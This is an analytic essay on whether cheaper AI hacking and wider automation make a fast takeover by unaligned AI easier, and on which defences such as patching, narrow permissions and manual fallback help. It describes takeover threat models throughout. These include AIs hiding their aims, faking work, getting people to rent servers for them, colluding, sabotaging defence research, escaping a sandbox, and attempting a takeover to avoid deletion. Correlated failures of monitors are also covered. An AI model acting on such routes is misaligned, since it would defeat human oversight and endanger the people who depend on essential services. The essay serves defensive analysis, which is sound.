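A quiet period would be good evidence about common attacks but poor evidence about catastrophes. Suppose insurers normally handle 1,000 claims a month from small firms. If the claims are independent, chance will rarely move that number by more than about 60, so a 20% rise would stand out within a month or two. If AI hacking tools became cheap and widely available but claims stayed flat for a year, that would be strong evidence against Murphy and Stone's argument.

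The same year would provide almost no evidence about the risk of an attack that shuts down a country's payments or electricity for weeks. Even four years without one would rule out only extremely high risks, since a yearly risk of 50% would still leave about a 6% chance of seeing none in four years.

A lack of visible damage can also mean that attackers are waiting. Spies who break into a power company may keep their access for years and use it only in a war, so until then there is no outage to count. Some intrusions stay hidden for months, as one did when an AI agent entered an Australian Medicare portal. The figures also come out late. If Verizon keeps to its usual schedule, it will publish its first full year of data from after October 2025 in about May 2027.

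Medium-sized outages would give an earlier warning. Outages of a week or more at hospitals, water companies and large suppliers are common enough to count, and serious enough to show whether failures spread and whether staff can restore service. A public register of them would cost little compared with one such outage.

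## Would these changes make a fast takeover by an unaligned AI easier or harder?

Fixing security flaws in software makes a fast takeover harder for an unaligned AI that has to break in, but does little to stop one that already has access. Giving AI more control over essential services makes a takeover easier, unless owners limit what each system can do and staff can still run the service without it. Nobody has seen such a takeover, so these conclusions rest on arguments, not measurements.

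An unaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. In a takeover, one such system, or many acting together, would gain lasting control over society, and people could no longer correct the AI. A fast takeover would happen within days or weeks, before people could organise a response.

### Why a narrow plan needs a brittle target

A narrow takeover plan relies on one or two means, such as hacking. It can succeed quickly only if a few failures disable most of the people and systems that could resist, and nobody can reverse those failures in time. An AI that shut down a country's mobile networks for an afternoon would cause chaos, but engineers would restore the networks and investigators would start looking for the culprit.

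Say a plan requires an AI to disable five systems at once, including the electricity grid and military communications, and each attempt has an 80% chance of success. If the five systems have nothing in common, the plan works about 33% of the time. If all five depend on the same cloud company, the AI may need to succeed only once, which would raise the plan's chance of success to 80%.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish four steps: the first failure, its spread, people's failure to stop it and their failure to recover. They argue that each step needs its own evidence. An AI that breaks into a company's computers has shown that it can cause the first step, but not the rest. Their paper is conceptual and gives no probabilities.

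Human extinction would be harder for an AI to cause than a takeover. In Scientific American, a researcher at RAND, an American policy institute, described four things the research team found an AI would need to cause extinction: extinction as an objective, control of key physical systems such as those that launch nuclear weapons, the ability to persuade people to help it and hide its actions, and a way to carry on without human support. An AI whose objective was only control could keep people working for it. But both takeover and extinction would be easier if companies and governments had already automated their factories, power stations and weapons.

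### Christiano's correlated automation failure

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how a takeover could grow out of ordinary automation. Its argument about sudden failure has six steps.

1. Companies and governments give AI systems more and more work because the systems are useful.
2. Developers keep whatever scores well in training. Some of the resulting systems may try to gain influence, and these score well too, because people give more influence to systems that behave well.
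3. While people can still correct failures, most of these systems continue to behave well. A few fail openly. For example, an automated company might run off with its customers' money.
4. People fix the small failures. If they do this well, there may never be a medium-sized failure to warn them of the danger.
5. Automation continues until society could not recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many systems go wrong together.
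6. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack makes some systems fail. Their failures worsen the crisis, more systems fail or stop cooperating, and people cannot regain control.

The first step is well under way, and the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were small failures that people repaired. But the agents in the largest break-in were trying to pass a test, so the break-ins are weak evidence for the second step.

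That step is the most uncertain. Christiano argues that training might produce influence-seeking systems because far more goals would lead a system to seek influence than would match what its developers intended. But he also notes that developers improve systems gradually, so a system may learn to do roughly the right thing before it is clever enough to gain anything by pretending to. He thinks influence-seeking is very plausible if developers take no special care. He considers it possible, but less likely, that it would emerge almost every time despite a serious effort to avoid it.

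The fifth step is about recovery. Christiano explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) why people might be unable to undo the automation. Once they have delegated their work to about 100 billion AI workers, they have no other way to get it done, and the workers could stop anyone who tried to replace them.

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) wrote that society had not reached that point in early 2023. He thought people would probably be all right even if every system built with deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, turned against them at once. Companies have since given AI much more work, but in power stations and other industrial plants it still mostly advises the people in charge. So his judgement probably still holds, though by a smaller margin.

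### Why many systems might fail together

Many AI systems could turn against people at the same time without a secret agreement. Christiano compares this to a revolt. A system that rebels alone will lose, because people and other AI systems will stop it, but it may win if most of the others rebel too. So each system might cooperate for years and then rebel as soon as it expects the others to. A war could trigger a revolt by making it harder for people to notice and correct problems.

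A takeover of this kind is easier in a brittle society, where fewer AI systems need to take part. Suppose a country relies on 100 important AI systems and a takeover needs 60 of them. Operators could shut down the first four that misbehaved, and the rest would have little reason to join. If a takeover needed five, those four would need only one more, and others might well join.

Training may hide the problem. When developers penalise a system for misbehaving, it could learn not to misbehave, or only to avoid misbehaviour that people can detect and correct. Christiano doesn't know which is more likely. He calls his conclusions speculative and doesn't regard such outcomes as very likely, putting their chance in the tens of percent.

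AI systems with a lot of influence would also have a reason to prevent a collapse, because they would lose the most in one. They might help people contain the first failures. But that would protect people only while those systems still needed the existing economy to achieve their goals.

### Karnofsky's army of ordinary minds

Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, that enough AIs could defeat humanity even with only roughly human abilities. He leaves aside whether they would want to.

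Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Using another researcher's estimates, Karnofsky calculates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That many copies would be more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

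Karnofsky expects AIs attempting a takeover to first find somewhere safe to run, where people couldn't simply switch off the computers. They could pay, persuade or blackmail people to rent servers for them, or stay on a company's own servers and fake evidence that they were doing their jobs. In July 2026 OpenAI was able to shut down its agents because they ran on its own machines. Shutting down AIs would be much harder if copies were running in many countries under other people's names.

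Christiano and Karnofsky make different assumptions about how far AI has spread through the economy before a takeover.

| Argument | AI in use beforehand | How AI gets control of essential systems |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Almost everywhere, including in monitoring other AI | People hand over control |
| Karnofsky, many AIs | Widespread, perhaps including robots and weapons | It uses the access it has and builds a base of its own |
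| Karnofsky, few AIs | Very little | It copies itself, recruits people and breaks into computers |

Karnofsky thinks the last case is in many ways the most dangerous, because a single AI could copy itself with little competition for computers. If he is right, slowing the spread of AI would not prevent a takeover. But people would still run the factories, power grids and armies in that case, so even hundreds of millions of capable copies would have few ways to act immediately. A takeover would probably take longer, giving people more chances to notice.

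### Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*

In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI kills everyone. In mid-2030 the world's dominant AI system releases a dozen biological weapons that spread without symptoms, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the few survivors.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, doubts that a takeover would be so easy. In *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025), he objects that in the scenario, the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are now. The scenario also has AI curing cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put air filters and sensors in buildings.

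His example for disease combines three defences. Cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of four, telling people within hours that they are infected by a factor of three, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, they would cut transmission by a factor of 18. A person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so this would reduce the number to about one or less, and outbreaks would die out. The calculation assumes nearly everyone uses all three defences and none makes another less useful.

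Buterin also thinks computer security will eventually favour defenders. At first, an attacker with a much better tool for finding flaws could do a lot of damage. Once everyone has such tools, developers can find the flaws before they release the software. He expects flaws to survive only in unimportant software and where people's intentions are too complicated to specify. He believes neither kind of flaw would let an attacker take control of the systems that keep people alive.

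This is the weakest part of Buterin's argument. Hospitals and water companies need rules about who may do what, and AI models are bad at writing those rules when nobody spells them out. A missing rule in a pump controller could be as dangerous as a memory error. Buterin supports his forecast partly with a falling trend in bugs per 1,000 lines of code, but an AI research tool compiled that trend, and it assumes the best available security techniques, which most essential services are far from using.

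He doesn't claim that people would win easily. An AI that already held a strong position might decide against attacking if the attack was likely to fail even partly, so defences could help without being perfect. They would work only if the leading AI didn't control all the world's police, armies and disease defences, couldn't hack everyone's defences at once, and didn't control information so completely that nobody tried to defend themselves.

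### Who would build the defences?

The replies to Buterin mostly concern who would make these defences and when. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, points out that in the scenario's bad ending every leading AI is unaligned. The companies that own these AIs have absorbed or beaten their rivals, so the AIs develop nearly all new technology, including the sensors and medical devices that Buterin is counting on. Abram Demski, another participant, adds that if one of these defences threatened the takeover, the AIs could fail to invent it or produce a poor version.

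In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Tom Davidson suggested a way to detect whether an AI was sabotaging work on defences. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the company would have some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo thought the evidence would be too ambiguous to unite people against a system they relied on. An AI could run many impressive defence projects and neglect only the few that mattered. But he conceded to Lukas Finnveden that the situation would be different if everyone at the company distrusted the AI and wanted the defences.

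They also disagreed about timing. Kokotajlo fears that an aligned AI six months behind the leader would lose, because the leader could think of an attack the aligned AI hadn't foreseen. Davidson replied that a takeover would require factories and equipment that take years to build, so a six-month lag might not matter. Kokotajlo is probably right about cyberattacks, which can take control of a company's computers in a day, and Davidson is probably right about attacks that need a robot army, which nobody can build that quickly.

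Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI takeover for many years, doubted that defences would come first. He asked why, if defensive AI reliably stays ahead, nobody had built one to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before cases appeared. This is only one example, but the fact that people are slow to install software patches also supports his doubt.

Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin's essay that a real attack would probably be messier than the one in *AI 2027*, that slower AI progress would leave more time for defences, and that people shouldn't assume the only safe path is to build one dominant AI and make sure it is aligned. But he still considered the outlook grim if a company and its government trusted a deceptive AI that was more capable than any other.

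### What Buterin's case needs

Buterin's hope is most realistic if several independent developers have AI of similar strength and at least one system is aligned. Kokotajlo would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects the extra work of aligning a system to take longer than that. A company that does that work would fall too far behind to help.

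AIs from different developers may also share the same flaws. Demski notes that even hundreds of companies would probably train their models on similar data with similar methods, so all the models could end up unaligned. Finnveden expects that unaligned systems could then cooperate and divide the gains. Davidson thinks one of them might betray the others in return for a reward from people. Thane Ruthenis replied that people could neither verify nor enforce a deal with an AI much cleverer than they are.

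Without an aligned rival, people would need defences they can check for themselves. Anyone with a particle counter can test an air filter, and a water company can test a hand-operated valve by turning it. A small program can check a mathematical proof that software meets its specification, whoever wrote the proof. But Ruthenis warned that a superhuman AI could exploit a bug in the checking program or let people misunderstand what it had proved. This is a good reason to distrust complicated proofs from a superhuman AI, but it hardly applies to equipment as simple as a hand-operated valve.

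The objection about sabotage is also much weaker for defences built early. Today's AI models make plenty of mistakes in their patches, but they probably can't hide a coordinated set of traps from every expert who reviews the patches. A water company that installs manual controls in 2027 will still have them in 2030 if it maintains them. The years before AI becomes much more capable are therefore more valuable if people spend them on defences that last.

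### Breaking in and being let in

An AI that an organisation has already adopted has its own credentials, while an AI outside it needs a way in, such as a flaw or a stolen password. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto Barten and Sammy Martin, 2025), an analysis written partly with AI, describes a similar pair of threats. In one, an AI becomes part of the economy and government, hides its aims and strikes once it has enough control. In the other, an AI escapes from a laboratory and launches a "blitz" on existing weaknesses, for instance by attacking power and communications networks.

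An AI might attempt a fast takeover early, even with a poor chance of winning. Barten and Martin point out that a system that expects its developer to delete or replace it may prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. It may also overestimate its abilities. Ordinary security could decide the outcome against such an attacker, because it would have little time and no vast advantage in skill.

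Patching software does much less against an AI that people have given control of a system than against one that has to break in. For example, a country might have 100 water companies, where stopping the pumps at 40 of them would cause a national emergency. An outside AI that could get into 50 of them through software flaws could cause that emergency. If the companies fixed most of those flaws, so that it could get into only ten, its plan would fail. But a model that already ran the pumps at 60 companies could stop all 60, however well the companies had patched their software.

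If 45 of the 60 companies let the model recommend changes but not make them, it can stop the pumps at only 15 by itself. It could try to persuade operators at the other 45 to accept dangerous advice, but they could refuse. And if staff at every company can restart the pumps by hand within a few hours, even stoppages at all 60 would be short.

| Measure | Against an AI that must break in | Against an AI already given access |
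|---|---|---|
| Patching and safer programming languages | Removes many ways in | Does little, except to stop it from going beyond its permissions |
| Passkeys and short-lived tokens | Make stolen logins less useful | Do little, because it receives new tokens as part of its job |
| Narrow permissions | Limit what it can do with a stolen credential | Limit what it can do with its own |
| Manual fallback | Lets staff restore the service | Lets staff restore the service |

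The exception for patching matters because a permission is only as reliable as the software that enforces it. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox through previously unknown flaws. An AI confined to giving advice could likewise gain control of the pumps if the software meant to block its access had a flaw. Permissions also don't protect a company if the AI can change them.

Using AI for defence can create a threat inside the systems it is meant to protect. An AI that finds and installs patches across a country's hospitals needs access to all of them, and an unaligned AI would want that access. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano expects that people will eventually need AI to watch for misbehaving AI, because they won't be able to keep up themselves. People would then have the same doubts about the monitoring AI as about the systems it monitors. A hospital can avoid some of this risk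 by letting AI propose patches while a separate system, with no language model in it, controls installation.

Manual fallback works well against an AI that controls only computers, since staff can disconnect it and operate the equipment themselves. It would be far less useful against an AI that controlled armed robots or had convinced the staff to help it. Maintaining manual fallback also costs money every year, and Christiano warns that a large effort to reduce dependence on AI could be very expensive. An operator could start by maintaining it only for the services that people can't do without for more than a few days.

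### Are the layers independent?

Many AI developers now rely on defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that disaster occurs only if all of them fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the protection depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. In their example, ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If every safeguard fails in exactly the same cases, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

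Most real sets of safeguards fall between these extremes. Suppose four AI systems each check for dangerous actions and each miss 10% of them. In 2% of cases, all four fail together, for example because training on the same data gave them a shared fault. In the other 98%, they fail independently.

| Safeguards | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| Four AI checks, fully independent | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |
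| Four AI checks with the shared fault | About 2%, or 1 in 50 |
| Ten AI checks with the shared fault | About 2%, or 1 in 50 |
| Four AI checks with the shared fault, plus a manual fallback that fails 30% of the time | About 0.6%, or 1 in 170 |

A fairly rare shared fault makes the system about 200 times less safe than it appears. Adding six more AI checks hardly helps because they have the same fault, but an unreliable manual fallback without that fault cuts the risk by 70%.

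Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in seven techniques for aligning AI, most of them training methods. They considered seven conditions under which a technique might fail, such as a sudden jump in AI abilities or a system learning early in training to pretend that it is aligned.

Three of the cheapest techniques have almost the same weaknesses. In the first, people rate a model's answers and training rewards the ones they prefer. In the second, another AI does some or all of the rating. In the third, a weaker system supervises a stronger one. All three may fail in the same five conditions, so a developer that used all of them could still be unprotected in any of those conditions. The second and third may also fail if AI systems collude.

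Some pairs of techniques are better, such as AI debate and representation engineering. In AI debate, two systems argue in front of a human judge, which could expose a system that is only pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering finds and adjusts patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. It might not catch a system that starts pretending early, but it doesn't depend on a judge or on AI systems refusing to collude. Together they cover most of the seven conditions. Both could still fail if a system behaved well in training and badly in new situations, a weakness Dung and Mai find in six of the seven techniques.

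Their analysis is a reasoned judgement rather than an experiment. They call it highly exploratory, and their discussion and summary table disagree in a couple of places. They also leave out monitoring, restricted access and emergency plans, so they haven't shown that these safeguards fail under the same conditions as training. Still, models from different companies often make the same mistakes on tests, so it is risky to assume that AI monitors would fail independently.

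Layers help only if an attacker has to get through all of them. Barten and Martin warn that victory in a single area, such as control of a weapon of mass destruction, might be enough for a takeover. Excellent protection for power stations would then make no difference. An AI that could try four separate routes to a takeover, each with a 2% chance of success, would have almost an 8% chance overall.

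An AI could also time a takeover for when the manual fallback is likely to fail. In the table, the fallback fails independently of the AI checks, but a real one might fail during a war or an epidemic, when staff are away and communications are poor. Christiano expects a takeover to begin in those conditions. An operator that rehearses manual control only on quiet days, with a full shift on site, won't find out whether it would work in a crisis.
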